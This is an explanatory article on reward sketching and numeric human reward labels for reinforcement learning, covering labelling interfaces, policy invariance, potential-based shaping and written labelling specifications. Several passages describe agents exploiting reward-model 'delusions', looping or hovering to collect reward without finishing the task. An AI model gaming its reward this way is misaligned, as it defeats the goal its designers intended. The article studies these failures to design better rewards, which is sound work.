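# Specifying Reward Values for Human Labellers, and Whether Precise Numeric Reward Sketching Is Feasible

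## What is reward sketching, and why ask people for numbers?

Reward sketching is a way of telling a machine-learning system how well it is doing. A person watches a recording of a robot or a game-playing program and draws a curve under the video with the mouse. The height of the curve at each moment is a number, and a learning algorithm looks for behaviour that earns high numbers. The technique comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) used it to teach a robot arm to stack blocks, lift cloth and plug in a USB key. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements replace an objective that is hard to write as a formula.

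### Trajectories, rewards and reward models

In the stacking task, a robot arm hangs over a basket that holds a red, a green and a blue object, and it should put the green one on top of the red one. A program called the agent receives camera images and sends the arm a movement command ten times a second. An attempt lasts 20 seconds, so its record, called a trajectory, contains 200 observations and 200 actions. Any part of a trajectory is a clip. The reward is a number attached to each of the 200 moments, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, until returns are high.

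A sparse reward might be 1 whenever the green block rests on the red one and 0 otherwise. An attempt that gets the block into place after 15 seconds earns 50. An attempt in which the arm grips the block, carries it across the basket and drops it at the last moment earns 0, the same as for waving about in empty air. An agent that starts out moving at random receives almost nothing but zeros, so it has very little to learn from. A dense reward also gives credit for reaching, gripping and lifting the block, so the near miss earns more than the waving.

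But somebody has to choose the values in between. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that when these are chosen badly, the agent collects the intermediate rewards and never reaches the goal. For a task that uses camera images of arbitrary objects, even writing code to detect "gripped" or "nearly stacked" is hard. People can see these things at a glance, so the idea is to ask them.

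Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why a person cannot simply replace the reward function: scoring every action takes too much effort, learning would stall while the agent waited for each score, and people find it hard to give numeric rewards consistently. A reward model deals with the first two problems. It is a neural network that learns from a limited set of human labels to predict the reward of new observations. Cabi and colleagues had sketches for 1,201 episodes of the stacking task, and the model trained on them could predict rewards for about 37,900 stored episodes, or 193 hours of robot experience. A reward model does not solve the third problem, because any inconsistency in the labels is also in its training data.

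### What a labeller can give

Ordinal judgements give only an order, for example that clip A is better than clip B and B is better than C. Cardinal judgements also give the size of the differences, such as A beating B by twice as much as B beats C. Scores look cardinal because 8 minus 6 equals 6 minus 4, but the person who typed 8, 6 and 4 may not have meant the two steps to be equal.

The table lists the usual kinds of feedback for the stacking clip. Its last column gives the most information each kind can carry, in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

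| Feedback | What the labeller gives | Order or amount | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | "Good", because the block ended up on top | Order (two classes) | 1 bit |
| Quality score | 6 out of 10 for how well the arm is doing | Order; amount only if the steps are equal | 3.3 bits |
| Progress rating | 70 out of 100 for how much of the task is complete | As above, with a meaning fixed at both ends | 6.7 bits |
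| Comparison | "Clip A is better than clip B" | Order only | 1 bit |
| Sketch | A curve with a value for each of 200 frames | Order within the clip; amount if the scale holds | 200 linked values |

People need a long enough clip to judge quality. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked people to rate clips of 200 steps, after finding that 50 steps were too short to assess behaviour. A progress rating depends more on the task than on the rater's taste. In *ACAP* (2026), annotators scoring a robot that puts four flowers in a vase give 25% for each flower released, and they step through the video to mark the frame of each release. Researchers now ask AI models for progress ratings too. The instructions in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) define 0 as no progress and 100 as every requirement satisfied, and specify that elapsed time and motion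 alone do not count.

It is harder to say how much information each kind of feedback provides per minute of work, because the studies use different tasks. The cleanest measurement is in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where 20 participants judged simulated moving bodies and gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. Even if each rating had only two levels, ratings would provide up to 14 bits a minute and comparisons up to 8.7. These speeds seem to conflict with Kaufmann and colleagues' view that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, although fast answers are not necessarily consistent. Someone rating a single clip also has to remember the scale, whereas someone comparing two clips can judge each against the other.

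Comparisons take longer when the items are long. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it, and each comparison yielded less than one bit of information. A better interface partly makes up for this. Users in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they worked on groups of clips instead of pairs.

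Sketching produces far more labels than the alternatives. Cabi and colleagues report that one annotator labels hundreds of frames a minute. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls sketching "one of the highest-bandwidth feedback mechanisms currently available", but reports a much slower rate of about 20,000 reward values in eight hours, or roughly 40 a minute.

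These counts overstate how much information a sketch contains. Frames a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same and deserve nearly the same reward, so 200 values represent far fewer than 200 separate judgements. Half a dozen points would describe a curve that climbs, drops and climbs again. Some current systems collect only those points. In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark the few keyframes where the state of the task changes and attach a signed progress value to each. A full sketch does let a learning algorithm compare any two frames in the clip, which gives 19,900 pairs for 200 frames, though many of those comparisons are trivial.

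### The sketching interface

In the interface of Cabi and colleagues, time runs from left to right and reward from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The labeller scrubs through the video by moving the cursor left or right, and the screen shows the frame at that position. One mouse stroke draws a curve that gives a value to every frame it spans. A green band at the top of the scale is for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. For a stacking attempt, the curve might rise as the gripper closes on the green block, rise further as the arm carries it, fall if the block slips, and enter the band once the block rests on the red one.

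The band is the only part of the scale with a fixed meaning. Below it, height stands for progress as the labeller perceives it, and the paper reports no set value for a grasp or a half-finished lift. It does report that annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better but often differed in overall scale, so the reward model was trained on the order of frames and on success, not on the drawn values.

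Sketching is one step in a longer cycle. A human operator steers the robot through some demonstrations, which go into a permanent store with everything else the robot has done. Annotators sketch rewards for a small selection of these episodes, including some from unrelated tasks so that the reward model also learns to recognise irrelevant behaviour. The reward model trained on these sketches then scores the whole store, and the agent learns from the stored data without moving the arm. When the new policy runs on the real robot, it often exploits "delusions", the paper's term for undesired behaviours to which the model gives high reward. Annotators sketch some of those episodes and the team retrains the model. Two or three rounds are usually enough.

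The final agents lifted the green block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60% under normal conditions, with ten starting positions in each test. In a separate experiment on the USB key, 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches raised the success rate above 80% within eight hours. The sketches were therefore good enough to train on, but these results don't show that a value such as 0.6 was accurate, because the training method did not rely on exact values.

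Cabi and colleagues say that sketching works where people can reliably compare two moments, which covers most handling of objects. They think it would be hard to sketch tasks in which variable speed matters or tasks with cycles, such as walking. They don't explain why, but it is probably because a single frame does not show speed, and a walking robot passes through the same posture at every stride, so no frame is plainly further along than the one a stride earlier.

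### Numeric reward before sketching

People gave machines numeric rewards long before anyone drew reward curves. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) trace the idea to animal training and list several forerunners: robotic and simulated dogs that learned tricks through clicker training, a software agent, Cobot, that learned its users' preferences in an online social world, and a virtual kitchen in which the agent added a trainer's reward to the reward built into the task.

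Their own system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), uses no built-in reward. The trainer watches the agent play a game such as Tetris and presses a key to approve or disapprove. The program turns the key presses into a number h for the agent's latest move. A model Ĥ(s, a) predicts the number the trainer would give for action a in situation s, and after each signal the program uses the error, h minus the prediction, to correct the model. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted number. Because the agent never adds up future rewards, the model only has to rank the available actions correctly.

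Trainers got only loose guidance on how much reward to give. Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* reproduces instructions telling Tetris trainers that they can press a key several times "to add strength to your feedback", but the instructions do not specify how many presses a good move deserves. *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Knox, Taylor and Stone, describes a later pilot study with 16 students. The researchers told participants that faster pressing counted as stronger reinforcement. Partway through, the researchers began asking for more frequent feedback, and the agents trained afterwards did better. However, agents that learned from demonstrations also improved, though the new instruction did not apply to them, so the study is thin evidence that wording has an effect.

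The size of each reward matters once an agent sums rewards over time. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers lean towards positive reward. In a task that ends at a goal, this can let the agent earn more by going round in circles than by finishing. They also noticed that every earlier system had discounted future reward more heavily than is usual with programmed rewards, and that TAMER had discounted it completely (γ = 0). Their experiments gave a justification for this practice.

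Other researchers asked people for preferences instead of numbers. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons of short clips with deep neural networks, arguing that people compare more consistently than they score. Reward sketching uses numbers again, but has one practical advantage over TAMER because labellers can scrub back to the exact frame and no longer have to react in time.

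The newest work, *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), returns to a dense progress curve but does not ask annotators for values. People mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly, and a program draws the curve. With six of nine subtasks done and the seventh half finished, progress is 6.5/9; if the robot drops the screw it is inserting, progress falls back to 6/9. In a trial with 12 annotators and 100 trajectories, this marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video. Direct numeric scoring took 2.6 minutes, close to the pace of Cabi and colleagues if "hundreds of frames" means about 200. Reviewers accepted 90% of the marked-up annotations without revision, compared with 76% of the numeric ones.

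### Clear rules and precise labels

An annotation was accepted if it followed the protocol, so the 76% figure means that about a quarter of the numeric annotations did not. Perhaps the protocol was open to different readings, or perhaps the annotators understood it but could not match the values it specified.

Numeric labels may be imprecise because the rule is vague or because people apply it inaccurately. If trainers may press a key as often as they like, two presses and five presses both comply, so neither number is wrong, and practice at drawing curves will not make the rule clearer. A rule such as "0.5 at the moment the gripper closes on the block" sets a correct value, so any departure from it is a measurable error. Even a labeller who knows that rule by heart may misjudge a distance in a blurred frame or move the mouse a moment late, and better wording will not prevent those errors.

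## When does the exact number matter, and when is the order enough?

A labelling error does harm only if it changes what the agent learns to do. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so an error that changes every policy's return in the same way does no harm. If a labeller draws every curve at half the intended height, every return halves and the best policy stays the best. The same holds for any positive multiplier, unless the agent also receives a reward on a fixed scale, such as a bonus written in code. Halving the sketches then doubles the bonus's relative weight.

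Adding a constant to every frame is also harmless when all episodes have the same length. Stacking attempts last 200 steps, so a curve drawn 0.1 too high throughout adds 20 to every return. The constant matters when the agent's behaviour determines how long the episode lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a task in which the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. A five-step route returns −5 and an eight-step route −8, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to every step changes these returns to +5 and +8, and the best policy is then to never reach the goal.

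Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena where falling off the edge ends the episode. If the reward is negative nearly everywhere, the agent can stop losing points by falling off. Their agent was largely protected from this because it chose between imagined futures that were all 100 steps long, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step would not change its choice.

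There is a complete description of the harmless changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a new reward R₂ has the same best policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ gives each situation s a number such that

expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(next situation)] = Ψ(s) for every action that was best before, and < Ψ(s) for every other action.

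The rewards for bad actions can be wrong by a lot, as long as those actions still have lower total reward once later rewards are counted. The rewards for different outcomes of one action can also be wrong if the errors average out. For example, if an action leads equally often to outcomes worth 1 and 0, and a labeller scores them 0.6 and 0.4, the average is still 0.5.

Reward is therefore only partially identifiable, meaning that several reward functions can fit the same data, even with unlimited labels. That does not matter if they all lead to the same behaviour, but they may stop doing so in a new environment. For example, if the better outcome above becomes 90% likely, the action's true value is 0.9, but the value calculated from the labels is 0.58.

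### Same order, different winner

Suppose a labeller scores two clips of three frames each. In the first, the agent stays at a moderate distance from an apple, and the labeller gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. In the second, the agent starts right beside the apple and moves away, and the labeller gives 1.0, 0.2, 0.2. The first clip has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. Squaring every value keeps the frames in the same order, since 0.04 < 0.25 < 1, but the second clip then has the higher total, 1.08 to 0.75.

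A much smaller distortion than squaring can also make the steady clip lose. If the labeller draws the middle level at 0.46 instead of 0.5, the clip sums to 1.38. Errors like this, tied to a particular situation, are much worse than random ones. If each of 200 frames has an independent error of about 0.05, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is off by about 0.05 × √200 ≈ 0.7. But if a labeller always puts "holding the block" 0.05 too high, an agent that holds it for 200 frames gets an extra 10 points.

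In some cases the order is enough:

- One clip scores at least as high as the other at every frame. No stretching of the scale can then reverse the result.
- The reward has only two levels and episodes have a fixed length. Any relabelling that keeps the order is then a multiplier plus a constant.
- The agent looks only at the next reward, as in the TAMER system of Knox and Stone.

The every-frame case probably helps explain why frame order and success were enough for Cabi and colleagues. An arm that stacks the block sooner and leaves it there is ahead of a slower arm at almost every frame.

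### How bad is a failure?

Order is also too little when the agent has to take risks. Suppose it can have 2.5 points for certain or gamble on winning 10, with a penalty of L if the gamble fails. If the chance of failure is p, the gamble is worth 10(1 − p) − Lp, which beats 2.5 whenever

p < 7.5 / (10 + L).

With a penalty of 10, gambling has a higher expected reward than the safe option when the chance of failure is below 37.5%. With a penalty of 5, that threshold rises to 50%. Both penalties rank the outcomes in the same order (win, safe option, failure), but they lead to different behaviour when the chance of failure is 45%. An agent trained with the smaller penalty gambles, for an expected reward of 3.25, while one trained with the larger penalty plays safe because the gamble's expected reward is only 1.

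Knox and colleagues use a similar case to show that comparing outcomes can leave out information needed to choose between actions. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is right if the prize is 11 and wrong if it is 9, yet the three outcomes rank in the same order either way.

A serious failure is awkward to draw because its penalty is so much larger than the other rewards. If the agent should refuse the gamble whenever the chance of failure is above 5%, the penalty has to be 140. On a sketching scale from −1 to 1, the range Rahtz and colleagues used, that puts failure at −1, the win at about 0.07 and the safe option at about 0.02. A small slip of the mouse would swap the last two. Labellers can avoid this by keeping the curve low for many frames after the failure, but then they also have to get the length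 of the low stretch right.

An agent also can't always learn from the penalty that expresses the right amount of caution. For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on programmed rewards of +1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. When they tried −5 and −10 for a fall, training did not converge. The invariance results concern the best policy and don't guarantee that an algorithm will find it.

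### Two labellers, two scales

Suppose holding the block deserves a reward of 0.6 and stacking it deserves 1.0. Ana draws those values, and Ben draws half of each, 0.3 and 0.5. An agent trained only on Ana's sketches has the same best policy as one trained only on Ben's, because the two scales differ by a constant factor.

This may no longer be true when the sketches are pooled. If Ana labels the clips where the arm holds the block and Ben labels the clips where the arm stacks it, the reward model learns 0.6 for holding and 0.5 for stacking. The agent then does best by never letting go of the block. But if each of them labels half of every kind of clip, the pooled averages are 0.45 and 0.75, which form a third consistent scale. The problem arises when the mix of labellers differs from one situation to another, so assigning clips at random removes much of it, at least when there are plenty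 of labels.

Random assignment is easy to break by accident. In the apple experiment, one contractor drew all 500 sketches for the first reward model, using clips of random behaviour. One contractor also drew all 200 sketches for the second round, using clips that the first model had scored especially high or low. If these were two people with different scales, the difference between their scales would line up exactly with the difference between ordinary and extreme clips.

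In *ARM*, a robot-learning method, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have annotators mark each stretch of video as progressing, regressing or stagnant, rather than give each frame a value from 0 to 1. They consider such values prone to disagreement because people have different ideas of progress. Ben's half-height habit cannot change how a stretch is marked, since half of an increase is still an increase.

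### Reward, value or advantage?

So far the number has been a reward, but people may mean something else by it. Reinforcement learning distinguishes three quantities:

- **Reward** is what the agent receives for one step.
- **Value**, V(s), is the total discounted reward it can expect from situation s onwards.
- **Advantage**, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the agent's usual choice. Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking a first and then carrying on as usual.

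Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching its dock and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9, and it usually takes the best action. One step from the dock the value is 1, two steps away it is 0.9, and three steps away it is 0.81.

| Move | Reward | Value after the move | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three steps away to two | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| From two steps away back to three | 0 | 0.81 | −0.17 |
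| From one step away into the dock | 1 | 0 (nothing left to earn) | 0 |

Someone sketching how close the robot is to finishing would draw something like the value column until the last row, where the value falls to zero but progress stays at its maximum. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in automatic systems. One model's score may represent progress and another's the chance of success or the distance to the goal, depending on how their designers calibrated them.

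When people score single actions, they rarely give rewards that an agent should add up. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Each person judged 24 separate moves on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, coded from −1 to 1. The researchers then added up each person's scores for a six-move loop that went up the path towards the house and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of +1.20. A dog that maximised its total reward would repeat this loop and never enter the house.

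This wasn't because participants thought that dogs live in the moment. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing, 92% chose the scoldings and praises. Seventeen people scored each move as correct or incorrect, and another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking the wrong way. Only one participant gave a pattern of feedback suited to a reward-maximiser. When 37 other people trained one dog over eight simulated days, 24 of them still gave feedback that let the dog gain reward overall by repeating the loop.

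The score also depends on what the learner did earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed people a virtual dog taking a safe but roundabout route, after two rounds of bad, passable or good behaviour. Everyone rated the same opening step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if passable and −10.8 if good. Ratings varied a lot within each group, and the positive average only just reached statistical significance, but the contrast with the other two groups was clearer. People seem to have been scoring improvement, which is close to advantage measured against the dog's current habits.

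That is a problem for anyone who wants one fixed number per situation, because a labeller who has watched the agent improve may give the same clip a lower score. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that treats the feedback as an advantage. It uses each score to make an action more or less likely, rather than adding the scores up as rewards. People used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

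In principle, an agent could add up advantages safely. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that when advantages are measured against the best policy, the best action in every situation has advantage 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and only the best policy reaches it. This can fail with estimated advantages. If the estimates are slightly above zero around some loop, the agent can keep increasing its total by repeating that loop. They recommend taking the action with the highest estimated advantage instead of summing advantages.

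### Paying for the change in progress

For the apple sketches, contractors drew the reward according to the distance to the nearest visible apple. This curve behaves like a value, but the agent adds it up as reward. Rahtz and colleagues note that the best policy is then to walk up to an apple and stay there, so they added a coded bonus for eating it.

Summing progress can work when the reward stays high after success. A stacked block stays stacked, so the curve remains at the top until the 20 seconds run out, and the agent gains by finishing early. Summing causes problems when success ends the episode or makes the reward drop, as with an eaten apple.

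The usual remedy is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Skalse and colleagues restate it as follows. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives each situation a number and is zero wherever an episode ends. Then replace the task reward R with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before the step and s′ the one after it. Over three steps the added terms come to

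(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

The middle terms cancel. If the episode ends there, Φ₃ is zero and only −Φ₀ is left. The agent cannot influence −Φ₀ because it depends only on the starting state. The best policy is therefore the same as without the extra terms, but the agent can still receive immediate credit for each step towards the goal.

Suppose a robot holds a plug just above a socket, at progress 0.9. It can hover there forever or try to push the plug in. The push succeeds with probability q. Otherwise, the plug jams and progress falls to 0. Either result ends the episode. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9.

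| What the agent receives | Hovering for ever | Trying | When trying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | q | Whenever it can succeed |
| Level of progress | 9 | q | Never |
| Plain change in progress | 0 | q − 0.9 | Only if q > 0.9 |
| Task reward plus shaping | −0.9 | q − 0.9 | Whenever it can succeed |

Rewarding the plain change removes the 9 points for hovering but leaves the agent too cautious, because it loses the 0.9 it has already earned if an attempt fails. With shaping, each moment of hovering gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. These losses add up to −0.9, which cancels the 0.9 already earned, so waiting doesn't protect it.

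*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a system that trains robots on predicted progress, makes the general argument against plain changes. With discounting, their total equals

(1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀,

so the agent is still collecting the level of progress at every step, only at a lower rate. Current practice is divided. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the shaping term to the task reward and sets the potential to zero at the end, as the theorem requires. Cao and colleagues use a discounted sum of plain changes in *Grana*. *Tev* (2026), which trains software agents on long tasks, gives up the guarantee deliberately so that a near miss earns more than a hopeless attempt, while making sure that any success outscores any failure.

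Shaping is attractive for labelling because Φ does not have to be accurate. Halving Φ, squaring it or learning it from Ana's and Ben's mismatched sketches does not change which policy is best under the task reward. A poor potential can only make that policy harder to find. The benefit of a good one varies. *Robo-Dopamine* reports 95.2% success on eight real-robot tasks, against 68.0% with the success signal alone, but in simulation the rates were 81.0% and 79.9%. On a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found hardly any gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping rewards, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale.

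All of this assumes that the task reward is right. *Robo-Dopamine* uses the same progress estimate to detect success, counting the task as done once the estimate reaches 0.95. If the model gives 0.96 to a plug resting just outside the socket, the robot receives the full reward for leaving it there, and shaping cannot correct that. An error of 0.06 in the middle of the scale would leave the best policy unchanged.

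## What does a written specification of reward values contain?

A written specification sets out which number a labeller should give in which situation. The fullest published example for reward sketching is the instructions Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors in the apple experiment. Contractors watched 50-frame clips from the agent's point of view and drew a curve on a scale from −10 to 10, where a height of 10 stood for a reward of 1. The clips were generated by a neural network that had learned to predict what the agent would see after each movement. Apples sometimes blurred, vanished or came back, and several of the rules were written because of these errors.

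### The apple instructions

Six heights have a described situation and an example picture:

| Height | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0 | No apple in view, for example because the agent is facing a wall |
| 2.5 | One or more apples in view, but far away |
| 5 | Close to an apple |
| 7.5 | Moving closer to an apple |
| 10 | Very close to the apple |
| −10 | Too close to the edge, or falling off it (in another version of the task, close to a red block) |

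Labellers choose heights in between for other situations, so the curve rises gradually as the agent approaches an apple and falls as it moves away. The curve stays at 0 or above while the agent is safe and drops straight to −10 when it gets too close to a hazard, with no values in between. If the agent is near an apple and a hazard at once, labellers base the score on the hazard, because staying safe matters more than eating.

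The remaining rules cover awkward frames and working habits:

- Draw 0 if the picture is too blurred to tell what is happening. If an apple is partly missing or see-through and you are unsure about it, treat it as absent.
- Draw 0 as soon as the apple is out of sight, even if it disappeared while the agent was still walking towards it.
- Add no height for a second apple.
- If an apple vanishes and then reappears as the agent backs away, treat it as a fresh apple.
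- Use the same height for the same distance in every video.
- Redraw the curve until it looks right, but spend no more than two minutes on a clip. (A sketch took about 90 seconds.)

Under most of these rules, the height depends only on the current frame. This suits the reward model, which received one frame at a time and could not have learned a score that depended on earlier events. But it also means that a height of 0 can indicate that the agent is facing a wall, that it has just eaten an apple, or that the picture is unreadable. A reward model trained on such labels learns to score an unreadable picture the same as an empty view, and much higher than a clear view of the edge.

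### Seven parts of a specification

The apple rules settle seven matters that come up in any task of this kind, though each leaves something open.

| Part | Apple instructions | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity scored | Nearness to a visible apple | Whether 7.5 describes a distance or a movement |
| Anchors | Six heights with pictures | How far away "far", "close" and "very close" are |
| Interpolation | Gradual above 0, none below | How height should change with distance between two anchors |
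| Precedence | Hazard before apple | Whether a hazard also comes before blur |
| Missing evidence | Draw 0 | Whether clear frames nearby may help to interpret a blurred one |
| Resets | 0 when the apple is gone; a returning apple is new | How long the curve stays at −10 after a fall |
| Memory | Only the current frame, plus a steady scale across videos | How to keep the scale steady over hours of work |

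Labellers who agree on the anchors can still get different numbers from the interpolation rule. Suppose two labellers both give 2.5 to an apple 8 metres away (far) and 5 to one 4 metres away (close). For an apple at 6 metres, one might interpolate evenly by distance and draw 3.75. The other might go by how wide the apple looks, which is proportional to 1/distance, and draw about 3.3, because 1/6 is a third of the way from 1/8 to 1/4. The arena also contains one large apple behind a gate, which looks nearer than a small apple at the same distance.

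Memory is a harder problem when a task has several stages. Rahtz and colleagues saw two options. Labellers can draw a separate curve for each stage, as they did for each apple, but then something else has to handle the sudden drop between stages. Or they can draw one curve for progress on all stages, but then they have to remember everything that has happened in the episode. An apple-eating score of this second type would stay high after the first apple, and a reward model given only a view of a wall could not predict the high score.

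### Scoring eight frames

Imagine two careful labellers, Cleo and Dan, scoring the same eight frames by the apple rules.

| Frame | What they see | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wall | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A small apple, far away | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | The apple, somewhat nearer | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | The apple, nearer still | 7.5 | 6 |
| 5 | The apple, almost touching the agent | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | The apple has gone | 0 | 0 |
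| 7 | A smeared picture that may include the platform's edge | 0 | −10 |
| 8 | A clear picture of the edge, with another apple beside it | −10 | −10 |
| Sum | | 15 | 2.5 |

Cleo counts the apple in frame 3 as close, while Dan thinks it is still between far and close. Both answers are defensible because the instructions give no distance for either word. In frame 7, Cleo follows the blur rule. Dan has already looked ahead to frame 8, so he believes he can tell what is happening and applies the hazard rule. This frame accounts for 10 of the 12.5 points of difference between them.

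The smaller disagreement about distance can still have a large effect. The agent received its coded bonus of 100 for eating an apple when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or lower within 15 steps. On the drawing scale, 0.7 is a height of 7, which the labelling instructions don't mark as special. Cleo puts frame 4 above 7 and Dan puts it below. If the apple had disappeared right after frame 4, a reward model that reproduced Cleo's numbers would have triggered the bonus and one that reproduced Dan's would not.

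Better wording could narrow the gap. A rule such as "draw 7.5 when a small apple is a quarter as wide as the picture" would give Cleo and Dan something to measure, and another rule could say whether later frames count as evidence. They would still have to judge the width by eye. The pictures were only 96 pixels wide, so a quarter is 24 pixels, and a blurred apple has no sharp outline. Rahtz and colleagues found wrong reward values in their trained model but could not separate labelling mistakes from the effects of poor video.

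### Progress from start to finish

Other researchers have managed with much shorter specifications. Cabi and colleagues specified only the quantity to be labelled (perceived progress) and one anchor (the green band for success).

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, fixed both ends of the scale: 0 means that the task has not begun and 100 that it is complete. They also defined how much history should count. If a robot reaches situation s from situation sᵢ by action aᵢ, or from sⱼ by action aⱼ, then ideally

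progress(sᵢ, aᵢ, s) = progress(sⱼ, aⱼ, s).

A stirred cup of tea should get the same number however clumsily the robot stirred it. In practice, the researchers showed people a stretch of behaviour instead of a single situation, because they expected individual judgements to be noisy. In a study with passers-by in a university building, the experimenter explained progress in detail beforehand, then briefly again at each of the ten points where participants gave a number.

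Their online experiment shows that scores can depend heavily on which quantity people are asked to rate. One group of 18 people rated a robot's progress in videos of it making tea, and another 18 scored the quality of its movements from 0 to 100 in the same videos. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on with the remaining movements. At the last step, the average progress rating was 23, but the average quality score was 91, presumably because the later movements looked fine on their own. A labeller asked only "how well is it doing?" could reasonably give either number.

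However, defining the two ends of the scale does not determine the ratings in between. In another video, the robot failed to pick up the stirrer and made the stirring movement without it. Yu and colleagues count this as five of six subtasks done. If every subtask counted equally, the rating would be 83, but the average was 61, so people may have given more weight to the missing stirrer. Even the flawless video ended at an average of 91.5, although a completed task is defined as 100.

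### Labelling instructions in recent robot datasets

Some robot projects from 2026 still ask people for numbers but give them more support. In *ACAP*, annotators see the scoring criteria beside the video and cannot see which policy controlled the robot. They may also give scores between the listed milestones, based on the physical quality of the result, and add a note explaining their judgement. This flexibility lets them score cases that the designers did not foresee, but it also lets their scores differ from one another's.

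The scale in *HELP* runs from −100 to 100, with 0 as the starting state and negative values for anything worse than the start. Before scoring, the annotator divides the task into milestones. A program then draws straight lines between the scored keyframes, so if frame 100 has 20 and frame 200 has 60, frame 150 gets 40. Interpolation is the same for everyone, but two annotators can still choose different milestones. A robot that stands still between two keyframes also gets credit for progress unless someone marks the pause. Each keyframe comes with written descriptions of the situation and the action and an explanation of the progress value, which helps a reviewer find out why two numbers differ.

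Other projects have people mark events and leave the scoring to a program. For *FLORA* (2026), a set of open models for labelling robot data, annotators fill in a table with each action's start time, end time and outcome (success, normal, suboptimal or failure). They must describe the visible problem when they choose suboptimal or failure. Where actions overlap, the program applies the more severe label, so annotators don't have to work out precedence frame by frame. But it treats unmarked frames as normal, so a failure that annotators overlook is labelled normal. *FLORA* also uses separate scoring sheets, on which people may award only the values listed for each step.

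In *Grana*, Cao and colleagues specify the curve's shape with a formula. Annotators mark a stretch as suboptimal if the robot performs badly without a physical failure, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle. They mark it as regressed if a failure undoes work, such as dropping the screw. Unmarked stretches count as nominal and earn progress 20 times as fast as suboptimal ones. If a successful insertion consists of five seconds at the wrong angle followed by five nominal seconds, the curve rises to 5/(5 + 5 × 20), or about 0.05, in the first half and to 1 in the second.

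An attempt that ends in a drop gets a different endpoint. For inserting a screw, the height just before the drop is

0.95 × min(1, T/9),

where T is the length of the attempt in seconds. Cao and colleagues chose 0.95 and nine seconds after more than 20 trials that included deliberate failures. In their worked example, the robot loses the screw after 8.33 seconds, so the curve rises to 0.88 and then falls to 0. It stays there for 19 seconds while the robot picks up a drill, takes it to the empty hole and puts it back. A person sketching that stretch might well have given some credit for all the activity. The factor of 20 is still a convention that somebody chose, but annotators who mark the same times always get the same curve.

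Keeping the marks also lets researchers change the scoring later. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), annotators marked the stages of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning bottles, along with errors such as empty grasps and dropped objects. The dataset includes these marks and the progress values calculated from them, so other researchers can redefine progress without rewatching the videos. If Rahtz and colleagues had decided afterwards that a second apple should count, a contractor would have had to redraw the curves.

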